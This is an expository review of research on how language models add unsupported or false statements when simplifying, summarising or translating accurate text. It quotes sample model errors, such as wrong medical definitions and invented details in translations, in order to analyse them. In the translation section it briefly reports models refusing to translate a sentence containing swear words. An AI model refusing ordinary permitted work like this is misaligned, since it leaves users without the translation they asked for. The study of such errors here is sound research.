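# How AI rewriting and explanation add false statements to accurate text

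## What counts as an addition, and when an addition is false

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text, and people often use them to rework existing text. A clinic might use one to put a leaflet into plainer English, or a student might ask one to explain a paragraph. Summarising, simplifying, translating, polishing and annotating are all rewriting tasks, in which the output should be based on a given text, called the source. The output often also contains additions, which are statements that the source neither makes nor implies. Many additions are harmless or useful, such as a definition of a hard word, but others are false. A reader who turned to the model because the source was hard to follow will find it hard to notice the false ones.

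An invented example helps to separate the kinds. Suppose the source is this sentence, which describes no real trial:

> In a 12-week trial of 212 adults, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo.

A placebo is a dummy pill, and mmHg (millimetres of mercury) is the usual unit of blood pressure. If someone asks a model to explain the sentence to a patient, the output might contain any of the following.

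| Output | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 12 mmHg more than placebo." | Contradiction | The source gives 4. The 12 belongs to the weeks. |
| "Systolic pressure is the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts." | True addition | Correct, but absent from the source. |
| "Systolic pressure is the pressure in the arteries when the heart rests between beats." | False addition | This describes diastolic pressure. |
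| "It works by relaxing blood vessels." | Unverified addition | Some blood-pressure drugs do and some do not, and the source does not name the drug. |
| "So it prevents strokes." | Untested inference | The trial measured pressure, not strokes. |

A reader can catch the wrong number by checking the source. The two definitions are harder to check because the source is compatible with both, and a patient who needs a definition can't tell which one is right. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), a catalogue of the mistakes that simplification systems make, includes a similar example. A simplification of a sentence about research on autonomous vehicles explains them as "vehicles that can fly", and nothing in the original sentence rules that out.

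The stroke claim contains two statements. The first, that the drug prevents strokes, may well be true, since lowering blood pressure generally reduces them. The second, implied by the word "so", is that the trial result establishes this. That is false, because a 12-week trial of 212 people that recorded only blood pressure cannot establish anything about strokes.

Deleting words can also create an addition. If a rewrite drops "more than placebo" from the source, the remaining sentence implies that blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg in total, when it may have fallen by 9 in the treatment group and 5 in the placebo group. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test collection for LLM errors, has a category for simplifications that introduce an unsupported fact by dropping information, alongside categories for inserted and substituted facts.

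### Faithful and factual

The table classifies statements by whether they are faithful, meaning the source supports them, and whether they are factual, meaning they are true of the world. A statement can be either one without the other, so the table has four cells.

| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The drug beat placebo by 4 mmHg." | "The drug beat placebo by 4 mmHg", where the source has a misprint and the real figure was 2. |
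| **Not faithful** | The correct definition of systolic pressure. | The definition that describes diastolic pressure. |

A statement can fall in the top right cell, faithful but false, only if the source is faulty. If the source is accurate, everything faithful to it is also factual, so any false statements must be in the bottom row. That row contains both true and false additions, and checking them against the source doesn't show which are which.

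"It works by relaxing blood vessels" can't be placed in the grid, because nobody can tell whether it is true without knowing which drug it refers to. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by labelling each claim true, false or unknown. Counts should keep "unknown" separate from "false", because an unverified addition may be correct.

### The trouble with "hallucination"

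Researchers usually call all of this "hallucination", which doesn't distinguish between the cells. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked annotators to mark unsupported phrases in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that nobody could infer from the article. By that scheme, the 12 mmHg is intrinsic because it attaches a number from the source to the wrong quantity. The other four outputs are all extrinsic, including the correct definition. Because the extrinsic category includes true statements, Maynez and colleagues coined "factual hallucination" for a true statement missing from the source.

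Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, show that a summary can add true information that is not in the article. In one example, the article mentions only a "Mr Juncker", and the machine summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was correct at the time and helps the reader. The researchers sorted 2,838 names, dates and numbers from 800 machine summaries. About 15.5% were true but not inferable from the article, and 14.8% were neither inferable nor labelled factual. A single hallucination rate would combine these into about 30%, even though about half of those items were true. The 14.8% overstates the share that were false, because annotators also used the non-factual label when a web search neither proved nor disproved an item.

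Maynez and colleagues had found that a much higher share of hallucinations were wrong, over 90% for their best model. The two figures do not show a trend, because the studies used different models and one judged whole summaries while the other judged single items. Those models are also long out of date, so neither figure is a guide to current systems. The finding that writers who know their subject also add unsupported material is more durable. The BBC journalists' own introductory sentences, which served as the reference summaries, contained such material in 76.9% of cases, slightly more than the 73.1% for the best model.

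Later authors kept the word "extrinsic" but changed its meaning. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an extrinsic hallucination is one that neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify, so the correct definition of systolic pressure no longer counts. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of human-labeled summaries, calls such a definition a "benign" hallucination and reserves "extrinsic" for unsupported statements that are also untrue. *HalluLens* (2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data instead of the source. The same correct sentence is thus an extrinsic hallucination, a benign one or none at all, depending on the paper. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition, and that the share of papers giving any definition has fallen steadily since 2021.

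Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to show how researchers can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A passage places him at 221B Baker Street, someone asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers state, for every evaluation, which body of facts counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. That seems right, and it takes little effort.

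The confusion also distorts measurement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment on 140 answers that two human annotators had both judged free of hallucination. A language model reduced each answer to its core only by deleting text, and human auditors discarded two faulty reductions. On the remaining 138, an automated judge raised less than half as many false alarms as it had on the full answers. So the judge had flagged many sound answers partly because they contained something extra.

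### Where a phrase in a rewrite comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. According to Huang and colleagues, the model acquires grammar and a large stock of world knowledge in the process. Further training on examples and human preferences then makes it follow instructions.

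When someone asks for a rewrite, the model receives the instruction and the source together as one text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Both the source and the model's training affect those probabilities at every step. After "lowered systolic blood pressure by", the source makes "4" very likely. After "systolic pressure is the pressure when the heart", nothing in the source helps predict the next word, but the medical text used in training makes "contracts" likely. That text probably leaves some chance of "rests" too, because textbooks often print the definitions of systolic and diastolic pressure next to each other.

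Cao and colleagues put this mixture into a formula. Let *e* be a name in a summary, *c* the rest of the summary and *S* the source. They compare two probabilities:

- the prior, P(*e* | *c*), from a language model without access to the source
- the posterior, P(*e* | *c*, *S*), from a model with access to it

The more adding the source *S* raises the probability of a name, the more the name depends on the source. For example, "Jean-Claude" depends little on the article, because any model whose training included European news is likely to put that name before "Juncker" without it.

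In the finished text, the number from the source and the definition from training look the same. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when text a model took from a document and text it recalled are equally plausible, no inspection of the output alone can separate them. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Context or Knowledge*. They asked four models for the capital of France, sometimes after the line "The capital of France is Paris" and sometimes after an irrelevant line about melting snow. The answer was "Paris" both times. When asked where the answer came from, the models named the document in the first case and their own knowledge in the second. The researchers then copied the stored internal state of the question and answer from one run into the other, without changing the document or the wording of the answer. Every report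 in the analysis switched, so the difference lay in the internal state.

That state is partly readable. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the internal activity of three open models. The classifiers distinguished completions drawn from the prompt from those drawn from memory, with scores of up to 0.96 out of 1. But these were short completions that depended on a single name, and most people who read a rewrite never see a model's internals. Even a reliable label would not show whether an addition is true. Brink and colleagues found that drawing on the intended source does not guarantee a right answer, and in the invented example both the good and the bad definition of systolic pressure would be labelled "memory".

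### When memory overrides the source

A model can also replace what a source says with what it learned in training. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, Findings of EACL 2026) tested this by planting errors in source texts. In its example, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is true but misrepresents the essay, and a teacher who read only the summary would not learn of the student's mistake.

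The experiment used 1,000 Wikipedia texts in which names were replaced with wrong ones by two methods. One method slightly changed a name's numerical representation and substituted the nearest word in a vocabulary, so that Einstein might become Bohr. The other used GPT-4o to generate a replacement of the same type. Models then summarised or rephrased the altered texts. A case counted as a correction if the output contained the original name and not the wrong one. The table gives results for the vocabulary method, as percentages of all replaced names.

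| Model | Summary: original restored | Summary: planted name kept | Rephrasing: original restored | Rephrasing: planted name kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.35 | 10.66 | 10.47 | 41.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81 | 11.42 | 2.39 | 56.18 |
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 10.01 | 4.98 | 56.79 |
| Llama 8B | 4.78 | 17.95 | 5.44 | 32.62 |
| Llama 1B | 1.88 | 29.70 | 1.21 | 40.78 |

The summary rates look small because summaries leave most names out. Among the names that the summaries kept in some form, GPT-4o restored the original in about a third of cases, and Llama 1B in about 6%. Corrections clustered at the start of a text. GPT-4o's summaries corrected 11.81% of the names in the first quarter and 0.97% of those in the last.

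Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more, which is consistent with larger models having more world knowledge. The pattern holds within the GPT-4o pair and the Llama pair. But o4-mini, a small reasoning model, has the highest summary rate of all, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The rate also depends on how words are swapped. With replacements generated by GPT-4o, which fit the sentence better, GPT-4o's summary rate drops from 5.35% to 2.11%. Some vocabulary swaps probably looked like typing errors, and repairing a typing error is more innocent than overruling the source. All of these models are now several generations old.

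The finding still matters for accurate sources. A model that replaces unfamiliar facts with familiar ones can correct a wrong text, but it can also add an error to a correct text that reports something newer than the training data or contrary to a common belief. Li and colleagues tested only planted errors, so their data don't show how often this happens to correct statements.

One line added to the prompt, "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text", roughly halved the corrections from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

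### A task that requires additions

The central difficulty with additions is that explaining a text or putting it in context requires material the text lacks, so a rule against all additions forbids the task. For example, a model that followed such a rule could not explain a sentence about systolic pressure to a patient if the sentence didn't say what systolic pressure is.

Human editors have long added material to the texts they simplify. *Elaborative Simplification* (Srikanth and Li, 2021) named this practice, which inserts definitions, explanations or clarifications to give readers the background they need to follow a text. Srikanth and Li count a sentence as an elaboration if its meaning appears in the simplified version but not in the original. They studied Newsela, a corpus of news articles that professional editors rewrite for schoolchildren. In one article, about scans of mummies,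 the editor added "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body." That is true but loose, since it fits a vein equally well. The next sentence adds that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy, which spells out what hardened arteries imply.

Deciding what is new was hard. Software picked out 6,207 sentences with no counterpart in the original, and people reviewed 4,178 of them and confirmed 1,299. Two trained annotators agreed well, at 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement between trained annotators and crowdworkers was only 0.37. Much of the difficulty must arise because readers differ over what a text already implies.

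Most of the 1,299 elaborations were specific to the article and not dictionary definitions. Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023), in *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, treated each one as the answer to a question a reader might silently ask, and sorted the questions by type. Of these questions, 34% were about what something is, 16.2% about examples, 13.9% about consequences and 12% about causes. In the blood-pressure example, "so it prevents strokes" answers a question about consequences. About a quarter of what professional editors add therefore explains causes or consequences, and a model asked to explain like an editor will add such explanations too.

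Additions written by professionals can also be false. One Newsela text explains natural selection as meaning "that animals that can change will survive", which is a common misconception. Populations change over generations, while individual animals mostly live or die as they are. The early language model that Srikanth and Li trained on such texts produced "A government shutdown is when there are no government services", although essential services keep running during a shutdown. Srikanth and Li acknowledge that their methods do not take factuality into account, and that many elaborations require knowledge that neither version of the article supplies.

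Wu and colleagues apply the older terminology strictly. They write that elaborations "are hallucinations" because they contain information that the original lacks, and they leave distinguishing helpful elaborations from undesirable ones to future research. This is correct by definition, and it is a good reason to stop using faithfulness as the only standard for explanations.

Researchers disagree about how much a system may add. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary and are true given the document and background knowledge. Li and colleagues insist that in law, medicine and science a system must reproduce its source exactly, including any errors. Most of this disagreement goes away once the task is specified. If someone asks for a light copy-edit of the trial sentence, adding a definition of systolic pressure is a fault even if the definition is accurate, because nobody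 requested it and the author may not want it. If a patient asks what the sentence means, the definition is part of the answer and should be judged on whether it is true. A reader can check the copy-edit against the original alone, but also needs a physiology textbook to check the explanation.

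## Explanations added for lay readers

A plain-language summary briefly explains medical research to readers without medical training. Its writer has to add explanations of things that the research report leaves unexplained. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews the evidence on treatments, requires both a plain-language summary and a technical abstract for every review. Comparing the two shows how much people add for lay readers, which gives a baseline for models that do the same work.

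### How much people add

*PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025) introduces PlainFact, a dataset built from 200 human-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. Four annotators with biomedical degrees compared the summaries' 2,740 sentences with the abstracts of the same reviews. They classed 1,213 sentences (44%) as explanatory additions, about six per summary. They found a related passage in the abstract for 417 of these but none for the other 796, so a reader could not have checked about two thirds of the explanations against the abstract. One such sentence correctly explains that gout comes from crystals that form in the joints when the blood contains too much uric acid. The abstract does not mention this.

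Only 82 of the 1,213 explanatory sentences were definitions. Another 533 gave background, and 512 described methods or results, even though an abstract is supposed to report those already. The people who wrote the summaries had probably also written the full Cochrane reviews, which are far longer than the abstracts, so they could add details that the abstracts omit. If a model receives only the abstract, any detail it adds about the results either comes from its training data or is made up.

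The 44% is a rough figure. You and Guo chose the 200 most readable summaries they could find, and writers of harder ones may explain less. Agreement between annotators on what counted as an addition was only 0.43 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). In the few disagreements that You and Guo examined, either the annotators differed over whether an explanation went beyond the abstract, or one of them had overlooked a supporting sentence. Because experts had written the summaries, You and Guo also assumed that every human-written sentence was true and did not test this, so PlainFact does not show how often the experts' additions are wrong.

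Readers may well prefer a model's version to the expert's. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group read human and ChatGPT-4o summaries of 18 reviews without knowing which was which. They judged the model's summary good enough to submit in 64% of assessments, against 36% for the human one. But the assessors rated clarity, detail and fit with Cochrane's guidelines, and nobody checked the summaries claim by claim. With early versions of the prompt, the model had hallucinated, omitted content or changed its meaning. The researchers revised the prompt until the output looked accurate to them. Most people who paste an abstract into a chatbot won't do this.

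### False additions by three early models

*FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did check the additions. The researchers had GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama-2 and Alpaca, each summarise 115 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. This produced 345 summaries. The researchers left out abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, because the models might have learned those summaries in training.

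Two fifth-year medical students highlighted every addition, judged whether it was factual and wrote down why. They also rated how accurately each summary described the patients, treatments, outcomes and findings. Both students annotated 75 of the summaries so that their agreement could be measured. They agreed well (0.86) about whether the 48 additions they had both highlighted were correct. They agreed less (0.65) about which sentences contained an addition, so spotting additions seems to have been harder than judging them.

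| Model | Summaries with a false addition | False additions in total | Overlap with the abstract's wording (0 to 1) | School grades easier than the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7.0% | 8 | 0.479 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 53 | 0.146 | 2.87 |
| Llama-2 | 38.3% | 57 | 0.136 | 2.92 |

Joseph and colleagues at one point call the 31.3% a share of additions, but their own table gives it as a share of summaries, and 36 of 115 summaries is indeed 31.3%. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, and the relation between the columns is more interesting.

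Alpaca mostly copied the abstracts, deleting parts and keeping much of the remaining wording. Its summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals, while GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased the text and lowered its reading level by almost three school grades. Alpaca had the lowest rate of false explanations of the three, but that isn't evidence of better medical knowledge, because a summary that explains nothing can't contain a false explanation.

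Joseph and colleagues also gave the models different instructions. They asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 for text a fifth grader could understand, but asked Alpaca to make the passage easier for non-native speakers of English. An adult learning English may need only simpler words, while a ten-year-old also needs to be told what a clinical trial is, so some of the gap between the models may come from the prompts.

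Some of the added explanations were false, but many were accurate. GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury that happens when your head jerks hard, and Llama-2 changed "third molars" to "wisdom teeth."

The first comes from the abstract of a study testing whether the drug raloxifene prevents diabetes from harming bones in diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote, "Raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". This turns the aim of the study into a result. It also omits the rats, so a reader will assume that the claim applies to people. The sentence is phrased as a definition, which readers tend to take as settled background. The student marked it false because the abstract presents this only as a question. That judgement required checking what the abstract supports, not what raloxifene does for people with diabetes. Some of the "false" additions in the table may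 therefore be unverified ones in the terms used here.

The other example concerns injections for arthritis of the knee. In the trial, morphine injected into the joint relieved pain as well as a steroid did, and the abstract calls morphine "possibly a better option" because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 reported this correctly, but then added that if "granny or grandpa" has pain from osteoarthritis, "an injection with morphine could help them better". The student commented that this was neither factual nor good advice, even though the information was "technically true". The student's objection makes sense because the trial found equal pain relief, while "help them better" suggests more. The advice also leaves out the knee, so a family could take it to mean any injection of morphine for any arthritic joint. Nobody had asked for advice, and GPT-4 probably mentioned grandparents because the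 prompt said that a fifth grader wanted to know what the passage meant.

Joseph and colleagues also counted contradictions, which appeared in 8.7% of summaries by Alpaca, 10.4% by GPT-4 and 25.2% by Llama-2. These figures are unreliable because the students agreed poorly on what counted as a contradiction. Still, about three times as many GPT-4 summaries had a false addition as had a contradiction, and false additions are harder to catch.

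### Staying close to the source

The same choice between copying and explaining arises in later systems. In SimpleText, a yearly research contest, teams simplify scientific text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025) describes an entry in which a language model revised simplified text to agree with its source. The revised versions were more accurate but often more complex.

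The top-ranked system for single sentences in the 2026 contest also stayed close to its source. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, told Claude Sonnet 4 to keep most of the original words, replace jargon with common words and add no explanations or new information. A program then scored several attempts and picked the best, giving the most weight to the share of source words kept. This approach works when a technical term has a short everyday equivalent, as when "dyspareunia" becomes "pain during sex". It does not help with a term such as "placebo-controlled", which has no everyday equivalent and needs an extra sentence for readers who don't know what a placebo is.

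The contest's organisers created a separate task for unsupported additions, in which systems must find the sentences that don't belong in machine-written simplifications. The error types include ungrounded content, leaked instructions and repetition. Condrey reports that the best team scored about 0.82 out of 1.

### Restating and explaining in newer models

A single score for a whole summary hides the difference between repeating a finding and explaining it. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, scored the two separately. They had five models write plain-language summaries of Cochrane abstracts, and processed each summary in three steps:

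1. GPT-4o-mini split the summary into single claims and sorted them into those that restate the abstract and those that add background or context.
2. For each explaining claim, a search program retrieved five passages from PubMed. Restating claims needed no search, because the abstract itself served as the evidence.
3. GPT-5.2 judged whether the evidence supported the claim totally (1 point), partially (half a point) or not at all (0). The score for each kind of claim is the average.

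Chan and colleagues ran this on plain summaries and personalised ones. The prompt for each personalised summary included a real participant's profile, with details such as education, health literacy and familiarity with various illnesses.

| Model | Restating, no profile | Explaining, no profile | Restating, with profile | Explaining, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.642 | 0.952 | 0.509 |
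| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.515 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.505 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.628 | 0.938 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.596 | 0.865 | 0.456 |

All five models did well at restating and much worse at explaining, and every score fell when the prompt included the profile. GPT-5.2's score of 0.642 does not mean that 36% of its explanations were false, for two reasons.

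One difficulty in interpreting the average score of 0.642 is that partially supported claims earned half a point. The score could mean that the evidence fully supported 64% of the claims and did not support the rest, or that it fully supported 28% and partially supported the rest. The share of claims with no support could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 36%.

The more important reason is that the score measures whether five retrieved passages confirmed a claim, and a true claim can easily fail that test. PubMed covers papers written for specialists, who don't need to read that a placebo is a dummy pill. If the search returns five passages about placebo-controlled trials and none of them defines the word, a correct definition gets a low score. Claims that restate the source are easier to confirm, because the judge checks them against the text that the model was summarising. Part of the gap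 between 0.976 and 0.642 must come from this difference in evidence.

Chan and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-5.2, on 77 claims that three medical annotators had also labelled. It agreed with the majority on 90.9% of them, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 can apply the labels, but it doesn't show that five passages are enough to settle whether an explanation is true. GPT-5.2 also judged its own summaries, which could have biased the results in its favour, although GPT-4o got the higher explaining score when neither model had a profile.

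The fall from 0.642 to 0.509 may not be due to personalisation alone. Chan and colleagues describe a trade-off between personalisation and safety, but their two prompts differed in more than the profile. In the plain condition, the researchers asked for a concise summary and told the model to use only the content of the abstract. In the profile condition, they dropped the restriction to the abstract and asked for a summary about as long as the abstract, with explanations of technical terms suited to the reader. Any of these changes could have produced more additions, or more basic ones. More basic explanations would be less likely to appear in PubMed, so the score could fall even if the explanations were just as true.

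Chan and colleagues had asked participants which definitions, background and examples they wanted. GPT-5.2 supplied 33% of these without the profile and 55% with it. A summary that explains more of what a reader wants to know will contain more claims that go beyond the source. To turn the explaining score into a rate of falsehood, researchers would need to have experts check the unconfirmed claims without limiting them to five passages.

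The plain condition also shows that a rule against outside content doesn't eliminate it. The models were told to use only the abstract, but GPT-4o-mini still found explanatory claims in their summaries. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) reports something similar for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models summarised 200 trials from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov for doctors, patients and the bodies that pay for treatment. The prompts prohibited information that was not in the trial record and instructed the models to acknowledge missing data instead of filling it in.

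One annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models did worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, followed by the accuracy of numbers and results, with 2.29. Since the only possible scores were 1, 2 and 3, at least 45% of the scored summaries must have received a 1 for unsupported claims. The three models had broadly similar patterns of scores. Summaries for patients tended to score slightly lower on unsupported claims, which Williams expected because plain language takes more paraphrase and inference.

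The sample is small and had a single annotator, and Williams's category covers any claim that goes beyond the trial data, whether true or false. The scores are therefore better evidence of how poorly the models followed the rule than of how often they misinformed anyone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in these studies, but stronger ones have since replaced them, so the exact scores will soon be out of date.

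### Explanations that fail without being false

An accurate explanation can still mislead. Participants in Chan and colleagues' study also discussed abstracts with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. One of them read about a review that found that programmes in childcare settings had little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot described what such programmes often include. That description may well have been correct, but the participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. Chan and colleagues suspect that the background made the programmes sound effective. This is plausible, because readers may assume that sensible-sounding measures work, but one participant's answers are not enough to confirm it.

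Other explanations are useless. In *A Meta-evaluation of Automatic Metrics for Elaborative Simplification*, Alshatti, Schockaert and Alva-Manchego (2026) had two small models write explanatory sentences for 100 news passages. Three people judged whether each sentence made sense in its place. They accepted 95 of the 100 sentences written by human editors for the same passages, but only 10 to 53 out of 100 from the models, depending on the model and the prompt. Of the 190 sentences that all three people rejected, 103 repeated the passage, 59 were logically inconsistent with it and 27 contained hallucinations. The researchers chose these models because their output was uneven, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger systems.

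The researchers tested two versions of the prompt. One asked for a sentence that would add to the reader's understanding, and the other gave the specific question the sentence should answer, such as what call centres do. The specific question raised the number of acceptable sentences from 10 to 31 for one model and from 37 to 53 for the other. When a prompt only says "explain this", the model has to judge what the reader doesn't know, and it can judge wrongly.

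### How small error rates add up

Even a model that rarely errs on a single explanation can produce many summaries with an error in them. Suppose a summary contains eight explanations, and each has a 95% chance of being right regardless of the others. The chance that all eight are right is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so about 34% of summaries, or one in three, would contain at least one false explanation. Eight is a realistic number. The human-written summaries in PlainFact had six explanatory sentences on average, and one sentence can hold several claims. The 95% is only an assumption, since none of the studies above measured the accuracy of explanations in a way that gives such a figure. The result depends heavily on it:

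| Chance that each explanation is right | Summaries with at least one false explanation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one explanation doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. A model may explain everything correctly in an abstract about common drugs and familiar diseases, but make several errors in one about a rare condition. Each sentence it writes also depends on the ones before. If it has wrongly explained a drug as a painkiller, it is likely to explain the results as pain relief.

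When errors cluster like this, fewer summaries contain an error, but the flawed ones contain more. The 95% figure alone is consistent with any share of flawed summaries from 5%, if the eight explanations in each summary are all right or all wrong, to 40%, if no summary has more than one error.

Joseph and colleagues' counts suggest that GPT-4's false additions clustered somewhat in certain summaries, while Llama-2's hardly clustered at all. GPT-4's 53 false additions were in 36 of its 115 summaries, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Llama-2's 57 were in 44 summaries, compared with about 45 expected by chance. GPT-4's clustering may have arisen only because summaries with more additions have more chances to include a false one. But if the clustering is real, a reader who finds one false explanation has reason to check the others in the same summary more closely.

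## Additions nobody asked for in translation and editing

A translation or a light copy-edit usually calls for no additions, so researchers can study additions by looking for anything new in the output. With an explanation for lay readers, they would first have to decide how much explanation the reader needed.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes hallucinations as much rarer in machine translation than in summarising or question answering, possibly because a translation leaves fewer choices open. LLMs later introduced a different kind of surplus text. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined translations that eight LLMs had produced for a 2024 translation contest. Most of the models sometimes refused to translate, offered several versions or explained their choices. Gemini-1.5-Pro did this most, and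 GPT-4 hardly at all. Alternative translations made up 83% of the commentary, usually with hints about when each would fit. The main trigger was a short input with too little context to settle its meaning.

Such commentary can be helpful, but scoring systems counted it as an error. When Briakou and colleagues removed every sentence that had led any model to produce wordy output, Gemini-1.5-Pro went from being in the top group for two of eight languages to six. They also found that a prompt to "output the translation and nothing else" worked quite well. Commentary is easy to see and delete, unlike an extra detail inside the translation.

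### Four grades of added text

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, call added text "overgeneration" and sort it into four grades by how far it departs from the source. They work at Language Weaver, which makes translation software, and they noticed the problem when their automatic quality checker rated some translations "Good" that should have been "Adequate". Human translators confirmed that the checker was missing added text.

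| Grade | What the output contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The same word or symbol over and over | "aspetta" (Italian for "wait") repeated dozens of times |
| Detached | Fluent text with little or nothing from the source | An apology for not translating a sentence with swear words |
| Partially detached | A translation plus a chunk of other text | "Certainly!" and an introductory phrase before the Italian |
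| Minimally detached | A mostly correct translation plus a word or two | "North Korea's" where the source has "its" |

Readers are more likely to believe a small addition than a large one. They can see that a page of "aspetta" is not a translation, but a single plausible word looks like part of the original. In one of Vasileva and Sim's English–Italian examples, a balcony's view of the sea becomes "breathtaking". In another, a large colour screen becomes large and bright. A shop that published the second translation would be advertising a feature that isn't in its English text.

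### The North Korea example

In the English sentence, "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program" is a grave threat to peace. The Dutch translation replaces "its" with "van Noord-Korea" ("of North Korea"). Dutch has an ordinary word for "its", so the model did not need to name a country. The name probably came from training data, where North Korea often appears near the words "ballistic missile".

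A reader can't tell from the English sentence alone whether the Dutch is right. If the previous sentence was about North Korea, the document implies the name, and the Dutch is accurate and perhaps easier to follow. If it was about Iran, the addition is false and the translation accuses the wrong country. If the model received only this sentence, the name was a guess, and it remains unverified until someone finds the rest of the document.

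Adding a country's name to a translation may be unwelcome even when the guess is correct. Diplomats sometimes avoid naming a country on purpose, and readers take a translation as a record of what the speaker said. Vasileva and Sim note that inserting the name could be politically insensitive in some contexts. In a news report, the same insertion might help the reader.

Human translators also spell out what the source leaves implicit when their readers need it, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim give several examples of LLMs doing this well. One translation into Italian expands "NSW" to "New South Wales". Another renders "A&E", the British term for a hospital's emergency department, as "pronto soccorso", which Italians will understand. Neither counts as an addition here, because the source already implies the longer form.

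A harder case is "Al's was around the corner", which was translated as "il negozio di Al" ("Al's shop"). A reader can't tell from the English sentence alone whether Al's is a shop, a bar or somebody's house, just as a reader can't tell from the other sentence whose missiles they are. But translators confirmed that "shop" was a good choice. The two cases therefore differ in the surrounding text, so anyone judging such additions needs to see the whole document.

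Useful insertions seem to have been much rarer than faulty ones, at least in older output. Vasileva and Sim examined 197 English–Italian segments that LLMs translated in 2023 and translators commented on, and 22 of these contained faulty additions. A program that looks for translated words with no counterpart in the source flagged another 59 segments, but only three were explicitation in the strict sense. Most of the rest were false alarms, for example where Italian needs several words for the English "get". The program ignored single added words, so it may have missed other useful insertions. The sample is also too small to give a reliable ratio. Vasileva and Sim took their best examples of explicitation from translations made in 2025.

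Newer models also fill gaps with familiar details. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studies systems in which one model passes a user's question on to another and should leave it unchanged. In tests on books, GPT-5 often added the medium to the question, which is harmless if it gets the medium right. But when the question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked the other model about a song of the same name by the band Lord Huron. The other model correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, so the user got the wrong year for the book.

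### How often translations gain invented facts

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for rare errors by having four models translate about four million English sentences, each into one of 11 languages. Three LLM judges checked each of the roughly 16 million translations, and professional linguists reviewed those that at least two judges flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, which make up a test set called HalloMTBench.

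In one example, the English speaker says "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs." The Chinese translation says that the speaker bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Sky is a British broadcaster, so Tmall would be an odd place to get one of its boxes, but the detail would seem natural to Chinese readers.

The confirmed cases amount to about one translation in 3,000, but the true rate is probably higher, because the linguists saw only what the judges had flagged and Wu and colleagues deliberately excluded minor additions. They report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of the invented additions, but they measured this on the confirmed cases, which the judges had already caught once, so the figure doesn't measure how many additions the judges missed.

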